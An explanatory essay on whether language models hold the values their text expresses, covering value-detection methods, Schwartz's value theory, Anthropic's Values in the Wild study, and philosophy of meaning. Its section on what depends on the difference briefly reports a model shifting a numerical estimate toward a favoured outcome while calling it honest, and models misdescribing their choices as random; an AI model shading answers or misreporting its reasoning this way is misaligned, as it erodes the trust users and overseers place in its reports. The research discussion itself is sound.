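# Whether AI systems hold the values their text expresses

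## What is claimed when a value is found in a text or in a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them questions that no fact can settle, such as whether to quit a job or how to deal with a difficult parent. The answers lean one way or another, and researchers call these leanings the "values" of AI systems, but they use the word for two different things. The annotator guidelines in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) define values as "character traits or behaviors expressed in text". *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgments.

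From here on, an "expressed value" means a value that a reader or program finds stated or implied in a text, regardless of who or what produced it. A "held value" belongs to the system and helps explain what the system says and does across many situations. Expressed values are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether a model holds them.

### One sentence in four settings

A model might write the sentence "You are entitled to set boundaries with your mother" in several situations. One user complains that her mother phones six times a day and asks what to do, and the model gives the sentence as advice. Another user asks for a short story about two sisters, and the model has the elder say it to the younger. A third asks for an English translation of a paragraph from a Spanish self-help book, and the sentence is part of the translation. A fourth is chatting with a counselling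 app whose operator has instructed the model, without the user seeing, to urge clients to distance themselves from their families.

A value detector (a program that attaches value labels to text) will give the sentence the same label, such as "healthy boundaries", all four times if the sentence is its only input. The label is correct each time, but it supports a different conclusion about the model in each case.

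The translation is almost no evidence of the model's values. If the Spanish author had written that a daughter owes her mother obedience, a competent translation would have included that instead. The instructed advice shows that the model follows its operator, at least when the request is this mild. The line in the story is weak evidence of what the model tends to write if the user left the characters open, but it shows little if the user asked for a sister who stands up to the family. Only the unprompted advice looks like the model's own view, and it is a single reply.

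In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits then appeared in the assistant, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. A model's fictional characters and its assistant therefore share some mechanisms. But the finding concerns the effects of training on stories, and it doesn't show that a story a model writes on request reveals the model's own values.

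Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Values in the Wild*, which extracted values from 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. In some of those conversations, Claude wrote prayers at users' request. Devotion guides the content of a prayer, but Huang and colleagues doubted that one could say the AI "holds" it. They also noted that a model which refuses some requests shows a degree of acceptance by fulfilling others. In a separate analysis of explicitly stated values, they excluded text that the assistant had merely edited or transformed, which would exclude the translation of the boundaries sentence.

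### The chain of claims

To get from the label to a held value, one has to make a series of claims, and any of them can fail even if all the earlier ones are true:

1. The text expresses the value.
2. The model put the value forward as its own.
3. It would do so again in similar cases.
4. It acts on the value.
5. Something in the model explains all this.

The claim that a text expresses a value is about its words, and it requires no theory of what wrote them. Huang and colleagues deliberately make mostly this kind of claim. They judge values from patterns in responses and say they draw no conclusions about "intrinsic model properties".

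To claim that the model put a value forward as its own is to make a claim about who is speaking, so checking it requires the surrounding conversation. That context excludes the translation and the elder sister's line, where the model was not speaking for itself. The counselling app is a harder case. The user receives advice that sounds sincere, but the operator chose its direction, much as a company writes the script for its call-centre staff. It seems best to say that the model asserted the value there, but not to treat the assertion as evidence of a preference.

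The claim that "it would do so again" is about a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A single reply cannot establish that. It requires testing variations of the case, such as a father in place of the mother, a son in place of the daughter, or a user who cares a great deal about family duty. Huang and colleagues have aggregate evidence of this sort, since "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice. But people who ask for such advice may well mention boundaries first. When the model supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. A model that repeats its users' values also has a disposition, but it is a disposition to agree with them.

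It is hard to test in a chat window whether a model acts on a value, because nearly everything a chatbot does is produce text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about beliefs, noting that when a conversational model contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement should count as its real belief. Coding agents and other systems that take actions offer more chances to catch a mismatch between what they say and what they do. One can also compare a model's stated inclination with a piece of writing that ought to reflect it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model first marks each of ten values as one to encourage, discourage or stay neutral on when advising a particular user, and then writes the advice.

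In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet depended on the answer. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The researchers then swapped the sides. The bet doesn't change the true number, so a systematic difference between the two sets of estimates has to come from the bet. Most of the models tested shifted at least somewhat toward the good cause. This is better evidence of a value than a model saying it favours charity, because the value changed an answer it should not have affected. Betley and colleagues still don't assume that a model pursues such values everywhere.

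The last claim is about what causes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model advises hundreds of users to set boundaries and drafts firm messages for them. A commitment to personal independence would explain this, but so would a habit of reproducing stock phrases from advice columns, or an unnoticed instruction in the prompt. The claim matters because these causes would lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar cases. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) sets a fairly low bar for the related notion of belief: a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer "helps explain and predict its behavior". One could define valuing in the same way, though many philosophers require more.

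Studies often skip steps between finding a pattern in a model's answers and concluding that the model holds a value. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, mapped the answers onto the same scale as those of about 95,000 human survey respondents, and concluded that the models possess an intrinsic value system. Answers on that scale can show that a pattern recurs from one query to the next. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will act. Nor can a recurring pattern prove by itself that an internal value system exists, because the pattern is what such a system would have to explain. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, object to a related shortcut, in which researchers merge ratings, choices and generated text into one profile as if all three recorded the same stable preference.

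### How one model comes to have many voices

Anyone who says "the model put it forward as its own" assumes that a model has a voice of its own. The way the text comes about gives reason to doubt this.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they train a network on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. To predict well, the network has to infer a lot about whoever is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which an ex-colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model can continue this story sensibly only if it keeps track of what David wants. The paper compares the pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters.

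In post-training, the next stage, developers set up conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust the network so that the assistant's replies come closer to the ones they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many characters the network can generate, the Assistant. They think it is sensible to ascribe values to that character but much riskier to ascribe them to the network, roughly as one can discuss David's ambition without settling anything about the author's. So "the model values independence" could refer to the character or the network. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports one result in its favour. Internal patterns linked to character traits, extracted early in pre-training, still shifted those traits in the finished assistant.

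The assistant's reply also depends on the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation, and on chance. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling procedure draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw falls on an unlikely token. The complaining daughter may therefore read about boundaries on one run and about her mother's loneliness on the next. Zhang and colleagues found that, even at a low temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers across five runs on more than half of the queries in a task of guessing which emoji went with a message.

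A persona is the character that a model presents in a conversation, and the default assistant is one among many. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used system prompts to have three openly available models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and put the same 240 questions to every role. They located the default assistant near one end of the main axis along which the personas differ. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models there, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings tended to pull them away. The default character may therefore slip when, for example, a distressed daughter talks to the model about her mother.

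How much a prompt changes a model's answers depends on what one measures. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models one-sentence identities as their whole system prompt. "You are a philosopher" barely changed the models' ratings of whether the world is good or safe, but it changed some answers on a broader worldview survey. The identity of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed many more of those answers.

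A model whose advice varies can still have values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, and allows behaviour to differ as long as persona and situation together predict it. For example, someone may be applying the same value when they tell one friend to stop answering the phone and another to visit her mother more often.

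### Schwartz's ten values and the portrait questionnaire

Much of the research on AI values borrows its vocabulary from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His theory includes ten values.

| Value | Goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
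| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for society and oneself | Conservation |
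| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. The table lists them in that order, so universalism and self-direction, at its two ends, are also neighbours. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both: seeking success tends to help with gaining status. Values far apart on the circle conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The boundaries sentence involves the first opposition, because it favours self-direction over conformity, which for Schwartz includes deferring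 to people one deals with often, such as parents. One could also read the sentence as advice about the daughter's own safety, which would make the value security.

Because of these conflicts, people are characterised by how they rank their values. Almost anyone will approve of both independence and consideration for one's mother, but people differ in which they sacrifice when they have to choose. Schwartz (2022) adds that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person.

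The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these priorities by having respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves, rather than by asking about values in the abstract. One portrait, for benevolence, describes somebody who finds it important to look after those close to them, and another, for conformity, describes somebody who cares about never annoying others. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the questionnaire uses portraits because people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in someone else.

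A model can also fill in the questionnaire. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item version, with answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and ran each prompt 300 times. With plain instructions, the relations among a model's scores did not resemble those found in people. They came much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules. A single model could thus produce hundreds of value profiles, each a list with one score per value. The result does not settle whom "me" refers to, and it is disputed whether a questionnaire designed for people measures the same thing in a model.

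### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes it in a way that shouldn't matter. A kitchen scale is reliable if a bag of flour weighs the same each time, even when the bag is turned round. Validity is how well a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A teacher who ranked pupils' intelligence by shoe size would get the same ranking every day but learn nothing about their intelligence. Intelligence here is the construct, the unobserved quality that the measurement is meant to capture.

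A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. On the emoji task, Zhang and colleagues compared how often a model repeated its most frequent answer with how often that answer was correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first figure exceeded the second by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.39 for GPT-4o. The emoji task has an answer key, but there is none for a model's values, so a researcher with a stable PVQ profile needs other evidence of validity, such as whether the profile predicts what the model recommends to the daughter.

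The same measurement can also be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. A count of "healthy boundaries" labels in the counselling app's transcripts is a good measure of what its clients are reading, but a nearly useless measure of what the model would advise without the operator's instructions.

### What depends on the difference

Anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour needs the later claims in the chain. If the counselling company removes its instructions, or lets the model send messages on clients' behalf, the old transcripts may not show how the model will behave. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) comes closer to the situations that matter. It turns 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that match different values.

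Developers also care about the difference because they want to know whether their training worked. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the study of Claude conversations, presents expressed values as a possible way to check. Most of the labels matched the company's aims, but a few rare clusters, such as "dominance" and "amorality", did not. Anthropic thinks these most likely came from jailbreaks, conversations in which users had found ways around the model's safeguards. If so, the labels described the text correctly, and the model's fault is a weakness under pressure, which needs a different fix than a domineering default character would.

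Context also matters when text is used to train a model. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Models trained to write insecure code unasked became broadly malicious in other settings, but models trained on the same code did not if the user requests in their training examples explicitly called for it.

A model's statement about itself, such as "I value honesty", is one more sentence that expresses a value, and it starts at the bottom of the chain like any other. In one run of the giraffe task, where an estimate below 40 million meant that the good cause won, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Self-reports can still be informative. Betley and colleagues also asked models which leisure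 activities they preferred and, in a separate conversation, had them pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. For the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the stated preferences correlated with the picks, although the models misleadingly described those picks as random.

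## How values are detected in text

Detection methods try to establish which values a text expresses, the first step in judging whether an AI system holds them. In most methods, researchers choose a list of values, split the text into units, label which values each unit is about, label whether it supports or opposes them, and add up the results for a document, an author or a model. The labels can come from a person, a trained classifier or a general-purpose language model, each of which is called a "scorer".

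### From a list of values to a score

A fixed list, such as Schwartz's ten values, lets researchers compare one text with another, but a scorer can't find values that aren't on it. The list also determines how specific the labels are. Schwartz's refined list of 19 values splits self-direction into thought and action, and the sentence about setting boundaries would go under action. Huang and colleagues let a model word its own labels, and it produced "healthy boundaries". Free labels keep more detail, but near-synonyms such as "clarity" and "clear communication" count as separate values until someone groups them.

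The unit of text labeled for values can be a sentence, an argument or a whole conversation. Short units are easier to label but leave out context. For example, a sentence that endorses a value might be a quotation that the writer rejects in the next line.

To decide relevance, a trained classifier gives each unit a probability for each value, and researchers choose the threshold above which the value counts as present. That choice can greatly change how many value mentions the classifier finds. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared a classifier's output with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did. At a threshold tuned for the usual benchmark score, it found 28% more than the experts.

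Direction can mean either the writer's attitude to the value or what happens to the value in the events described. "Her mother's calls leave her no life of her own" describes a loss of independence, but its writer probably favours independence. The annotation guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, use the same negative label for a sentence that speaks negatively of the value and one that describes someone disregarding the value.

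Adding up the labels doesn't make the errors cancel out. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will report 11.3% for manifestos (half of 14%, plus 5% of the remaining 86%) and 7.7% for news. The average of the two is nearly right, but the difference has shrunk from 8 points to 3.6. If the error rates are the same in both groups, then on average:

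measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true difference

Classifier errors would also shrink the measured difference between two chatbots if the error rates were the same for both. If the rates differ, the measured difference can also be too large. The classifier that Yeste and Rosso tested wrongly found concern for other people's welfare in 8.1% of manifesto sentences that lacked it, compared with 2.8% of news sentences that lacked it.

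### How far human readers agree

Researchers check scorers against human labels, so those labels need to be reliable. Two common measures of that reliability, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, equal 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Agreement on value labels often falls around the middle of that range. Kiesel (2023), in *Task 4. ValueEval*, reports an alpha of 0.49 for crowdworkers who labelled the values behind short arguments. More than 70 value scholars annotated a later collection of news and manifestos in nine languages. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 0.546 overall for that collection, ranging from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek, while Yeste and Rosso cite 0.486. Agreement was higher in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, where two annotators reached a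 kappa of 0.81 when they marked whether a text encouraged a value, discouraged it, discussed it neutrally or did not address it.

In the nine-language collection, the Hebrew team found a value in 86% of sentences, while the French and English teams found one in about 30%. The Hebrew texts may have expressed values more often, or the Hebrew team may have been quicker to label a sentence as expressing one. Because each language had its own team, it is impossible to distinguish these explanations from the labels alone.

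The result also depends on what counts as agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two language models assigned the same main value to each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two people per text then independently picked the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. At least one of them chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%.

A text can fit two values equally well, as the sentence about boundaries does, so people can disagree about its label without anyone making a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and finds that language models disagreed with human coders most where the coders disagreed with each other, which suggests that the texts or the coding rules were ambiguous. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative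 language in TED talks, also finds that people and models struggled with the same categories.

Agreement among annotators does not prove that a label is right, because they may share a blind spot. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) notes that all annotators of one widely used set of 5,270 arguments came from a Western background.

### Trained classifiers and the ValueEval competitions

Much of the earlier work on automatic detection came out of ValueEval, a competition whose organisers published labelled texts and scored teams' classifiers on texts with hidden labels. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the 9,324 arguments collected for the 2023 edition from sources that included a debate website, newspaper editorials and Islamic religious texts. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for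 54 values, which the organisers grouped into 20 categories. For example, the argument that economic sanctions should be kept because they provide security and ensure fair treatment is labelled "societal security" and "concern for others".

Thirty-nine teams took part, and the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.56. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the sentences or arguments that express a value and flags few others.

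The 2024 edition was much harder. It used news and manifestos in nine languages, split into sentences, with Schwartz's list of 19 values. The best F1 score was 0.39, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. The organisers also ran the 2023 winner on the new texts without retraining it. It scored 0.20, below the 0.24 of a simple classifier trained on the new data. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that value detectors did not yet work robustly across genres. Chatbot replies are yet another genre, so anyone applying such a classifier to them would have to test it on them first. Detecting rare values was also a problem. The 2024 winner scored zero on humility, which only 0.2% of the sentences expressed.

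Text written by people, like text written by AI, may not reflect its author's values. Of the 9,324 arguments from 2023, 7,368 came from a collection for which crowdworkers had to write one argument for and one against a given position. A classifier could label all of these arguments correctly without revealing what any crowdworker believed.

General-purpose language models are convenient scorers because they need no training on labelled examples, but early results were mixed. In the 2024 competition, a team that simply prompted GPT-4o scored 0.25. Yeste and Rosso tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, which counted 61% to 86% too many value mentions when prompted with labelled examples and 54% too few after fine-tuning. The prompted version also found more appeals to excitement and novelty in news than in manifestos, when the reverse was true. Newer models may well do better. *Observational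 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, though its tasks were yes-or-no questions from political science rather than lists of values.

### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Huang and colleagues also used a language model as their scorer and applied it to an AI system's conversations. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered out those that mainly called for facts, leaving 308,210 "subjective" conversations, 44% of the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the AI and the user expressed in each. To protect privacy, no person read these conversations.

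The result was 3,307 different labels for the AI's values, with an average of 4.0 per conversation. Only 1.4% of conversations had none. The table shows the eight most common labels and how often the scorer found each one in the AI's text and in the user's, as a share of subjective conversations. The users' figures are lower partly because the scorer counted only values that users stated outright.

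| Label | Expressed by the AI | Expressed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | 1.0% or less |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The five most common labels made up nearly a quarter of all mentions of AI values, while three quarters of the labels each occurred in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. When the researchers grouped the labels, practical values made up 31.4% of mentions and epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%. A scorer restricted to Schwartz's list would have had few labels for either group.

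Many of the less common labels depended on the task. For example, "historical accuracy" was associated with Claude's answers about controversial historical events, and "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics. An association means that a label came up more often with a task than it would have if labels and tasks were unrelated. The label may still be absent from most conversations about that task.

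Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in 42.7% of the subjective conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Excluding the conversations in which the user expressed no clear values, about a third of the total, the rate of strong resistance was nearly 5%. Strong resistance includes every conversation in which Claude refused a request or declined to answer at any point, and it typically involved users who wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content. The 3.0% therefore largely reflects how often users asked for things that Claude refuses. In a separate sample from Claude 3 Opus, the rate was 9.5%, but people also used that model more for creative and academic writing.

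The meaning of these numbers depends on how "value" is defined. Huang and colleagues define a value as a "normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response", but elsewhere they describe it as a consideration that "guides" how the model arrives at a response. The second wording makes a causal claim, and a transcript can only show that a response looks as if a consideration had guided it. The first wording fits both the method and the researchers' disclaimer about intrinsic properties better.

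The researchers' instructions to the scorer broaden the definition further by telling it to look for places where the AI "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them". In one of their worked examples, from a public set of chatbot logs, a user wants shorter product titles for artificial vegetables and cakes, and the chatbot shortens them. The scorer labelled the chatbot's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, and the user's as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. When the researchers used a narrower prompt that asked only for values the AI had explicitly stated, the answer was "none".

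Some of the finding that Claude mirrors its users follows from the definition. In the example, "clarity" and "efficiency" appear for both the user and the chatbot because the chatbot did what the user asked. In the main sample, when a user expressed professionalism, Claude received the same label 69.1% of the time, and it is hard to know how much of that is more than competent help with a professional task.

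With the narrower prompt, the reported rate for helpfulness falls from 23.4% to 2.5%, partly because the scorer is told to ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. Huang and colleagues considered removing such baseline values from the main analysis but kept them because service to the user is a large part of what Claude expresses. Keeping them is reasonable for describing Claude's replies, but it makes the counts less useful as evidence of what Claude would favour if no one had asked.

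### What the 98.8% approval rate validates

Six reviewers checked the scorer's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They approved its labels for the AI's values in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%). Each reviewer considered which values they would have named, checked whether the labels covered them, and judged whether the scorer's written reasoning inferred too much or too little.

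The check supports the claim that the labels reasonably describe the conversations. It is fairly lenient, because a reader who sees a plausible label and an argument for it will often accept it, even if they would have chosen a different one unprompted. The study of Russian texts, where people chose independently, shows how much lower a result can be under a stricter criterion. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether their reviewers agreed with each other, which they call a limitation.

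Approval was lower for other parts of the analysis, at 93.8% for the users' values and 90.0% for whether Claude supported or resisted them. A 10% error rate could distort a category as small as strong resistance, although much of the difficulty was in distinguishing degrees of support or resistance.

The reviewers checked labels against the study's own definition, so even unanimous approval couldn't show that Claude holds the values. By that definition, "religious devotion" is a correct label for the prayers that Claude wrote on request, and a reviewer should approve it. More reviewers would make us more confident in the label, but we still wouldn't know what Claude would write for an atheist.

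### Generative Psychometrics for Values

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), a method for scoring the values of authors rather than texts. The method assumes that people notice what matters to them. For example, when a town plans a new park, one resident might think of the fun and another of the cost.

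GPV cuts a text into chunks of up to 250 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each chunk into a list of "perceptions", short statements of how the author sees something, such as feeling happy about meeting old classmates. A second model called ValueLlama, which the researchers fine-tuned for this purpose, judges whether each perception is relevant to a given value. If it is, the model estimates how likely the perception is to support or oppose the value:

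score = probability of support − probability of opposition

The author's score for a value is the average over all perceptions relevant to it. In a test on 200 questionnaire statements about values that the researchers had kept out of training, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly for 90.0% and direction for 91.5%.

Ye and colleagues then applied GPV to 791 personal blogs. They found that 86.6% of the perceptions pointed in the same direction as their author's average score, and took this as a sign of stability. But most bloggers score in favour of achievement and against conformity, so agreement should be high even if the tool couldn't tell one blogger from another. According to the counts in their appendix, 84.5% of the perceptions would match if every blogger were assigned the same direction on each value. The 86.6% is therefore very weak evidence of stable differences between people.

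The researchers also compared GPV with an older tool that counts words from a dictionary of values. When both tools measured the same value, their scores correlated at 0.14 at most, and for power and hedonism the correlation was practically zero. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are not strong, but take them as support for GPV because most have the expected sign. They also show that the dictionary tool makes mistakes. In one post, it counted "money" towards the value of power although the writer had only picked some up, and it counted "friendly" although the word described a classmate. GPV avoided both mistakes, but because the older tool makes them, agreement with it could not have validated GPV.

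The questions for AI models were open-ended ones that GPT-4o wrote about dilemmas, such as whether to defend a friend at work at the risk of one's own job. GPV then scored the answers of 17 models. The consistency figure, 86.8%, is again barely above the 86.5% that would result from treating all the models as identical.

Two other results look better for GPV. Its scores for different values were related roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts, while questionnaire scores were not. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because ValueLlama learned during training how values relate. If so, some of the structure comes from the scorer rather than the 17 models. GPV scores were also 85.6% accurate at predicting which of two models had the better safety rating, compared with 56.7% for questionnaire scores. However, GPV scored answers to prompts from the same benchmark project that supplied the safety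 ratings, so the scores and ratings may both reflect how readily a model refuses. Each round of the test also covered only four models.

In GPV's parsing step, the researchers instruct GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the perceptions of "the author". The writer of a personal blog is usually speaking for themselves, but applying this step to a chatbot's answer assumes that the model is too. This more basic assumption is the second claim in the chain and needs its own evidence.

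### Which errors better detection would cure

Mistaking a mention of a value for an endorsement is mostly a detection error. An answer that explains why medieval villagers prized obedience mentions conformity without recommending it. Researchers can give scorers a label for such cases. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), for example, uses a scale with a level for values that are mentioned in a text but play no significant role in its reasoning. Scorers still need enough context to see who is speaking, and people find these distinctions hard too. When Chetvergov and colleagues had three annotators mark values in model responses as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction, agreement was only about 0.40.

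Counting criticism of a value as its presence is an easier error to fix, and sometimes the scoring rule causes it. The annotators for ValueEval 2024 recorded whether each sentence presented a value as attained or constrained, but the scoring for the main detection task merged the two. Merging them is fine for finding which values a newspaper writes about, but not for finding which ones it favours, because an editorial against blind obedience would add to its conformity score. Telling attained from constrained seems easier than detecting the value in the first place. Once a value had been found, the best classifiers scored 0.83 on this distinction, against 0.52 for guessing. Researchers would also have to record the writer's attitude separately from the events described, or the sentence about the daughter with no life of her own would count against independence.

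Even a correctly labelled value may reflect the user's request rather than the model's own values. Suppose a user asks for a birthday toast that praises a father's strictness. A perfect scorer would label the toast with conformity or tradition, but that wouldn't show that the model favours strict fathers. One test would be to request a toast to a lenient father too, and see whether the model writes it less readily or less well. Huang and colleagues' narrower prompt helps a little, because it excludes text that is only as value-laden as the user's directions require, but it can't show what the model would have done with different directions. If everything a model writes is a kind of role-play, as some researchers think, the same problem applies to unprompted advice.

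The scorer's biases can be partly corrected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude, trained to be helpful, may be predisposed to see helpfulness in Claude's replies, though they add that it may also understand those replies better than another model would. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* describes a related experiment, in which one copy of a model wrote about a value in a social setting and another copy guessed the value. The copies did well overall but had the most trouble with self-enhancement. Their success shows that copies of a model understand each other, but outside readers might still read the same text differently.

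Chetvergov and colleagues found that scorers disagree even about the same answers, so using several can expose a leaning. Human labels can then help correct it. Yeste and Rosso used about 58 annotated documents per language to adjust their classifier's estimates separately for each language, and detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, up from 49%. But such a correction makes the scorer match the annotators, including any leanings they have. The Hebrew team found values in nearly three times as many sentences as the French team, and the correction would have carried over whatever caused that difference.

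## What it would take for a model to hold a value

Deciding whether a model holds the values its text expresses requires an account of what it is to hold a value. Without one, even a perfect value detector would leave the question open. Philosophers had not agreed on such an account for people before chatbots arrived. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces many of the disputes about language models to older disagreements about language and cognition.

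### Meaning, assertion and valuing

When a model produces the sentence "You are entitled to set boundaries with your mother", we can ask whether the sentence means what it seems to mean, whether the model asserts it, and whether the model values the daughter's independence. The answers can differ. A photocopy of the sentence has a meaning, but the photocopier asserts nothing. An insincere counsellor asserts the sentence without caring about the daughter. A brother who drives his sister to job interviews against their father's wishes may value her independence without ever mentioning it.

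*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a person who recites French sentences by sound without knowing any French. The sentences may not mean anything when that person says them, but the person clearly has beliefs and desires.

A model's text could be meaningful even if the model had no values, and proof that the text was meaningless would not by itself rule out values. The debate about meaning matters here mainly because it depends on whether models have intentions, and it is hard to see how something without intentions could have values.

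### Borrowed meaning and missing intentions

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses "bibliotechnism" for the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, the model's text can still mean something, but its meaning derives entirely from the people who wrote the training data. Similarly, the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because the copy was caused, through the original page, by an author who was writing about him, even if the page fell into the photocopier by accident.

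Models often write new sentences, so borrowing has to work for those too. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that swaps each name in a sentence for another name from its data. Given a line about Shakespeare's birth, it might output "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copies the words and preserves their structure. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. They produce intelligible text because they learn from it, and they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. A program that drew words at random might produce the same sentence about Plato by luck, but its output would mean nothing.

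If bibliotechnism is right, the advice about boundaries passes on what columnists, therapists and forum users wrote. Any values it expresses are theirs, much as the values in a library book are the author's rather than the library's.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data used it for him, so there is no earlier reference to borrow. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for a particular thing. So either the model had such an intention, or a person supplied it, or the name refers to no one.

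The user presumably wanted the new name to stand for whoever the text describes. But the name in the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, so the user's intention doesn't seem to be what makes it refer to him. Appealing to readers instead would count too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only before rainy days, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

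A defender of bibliotechnism can still deny that the invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, though it means dismissing text that looks meaningful. They conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. But even if a model intends to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", that is little evidence that it cares about liberty.

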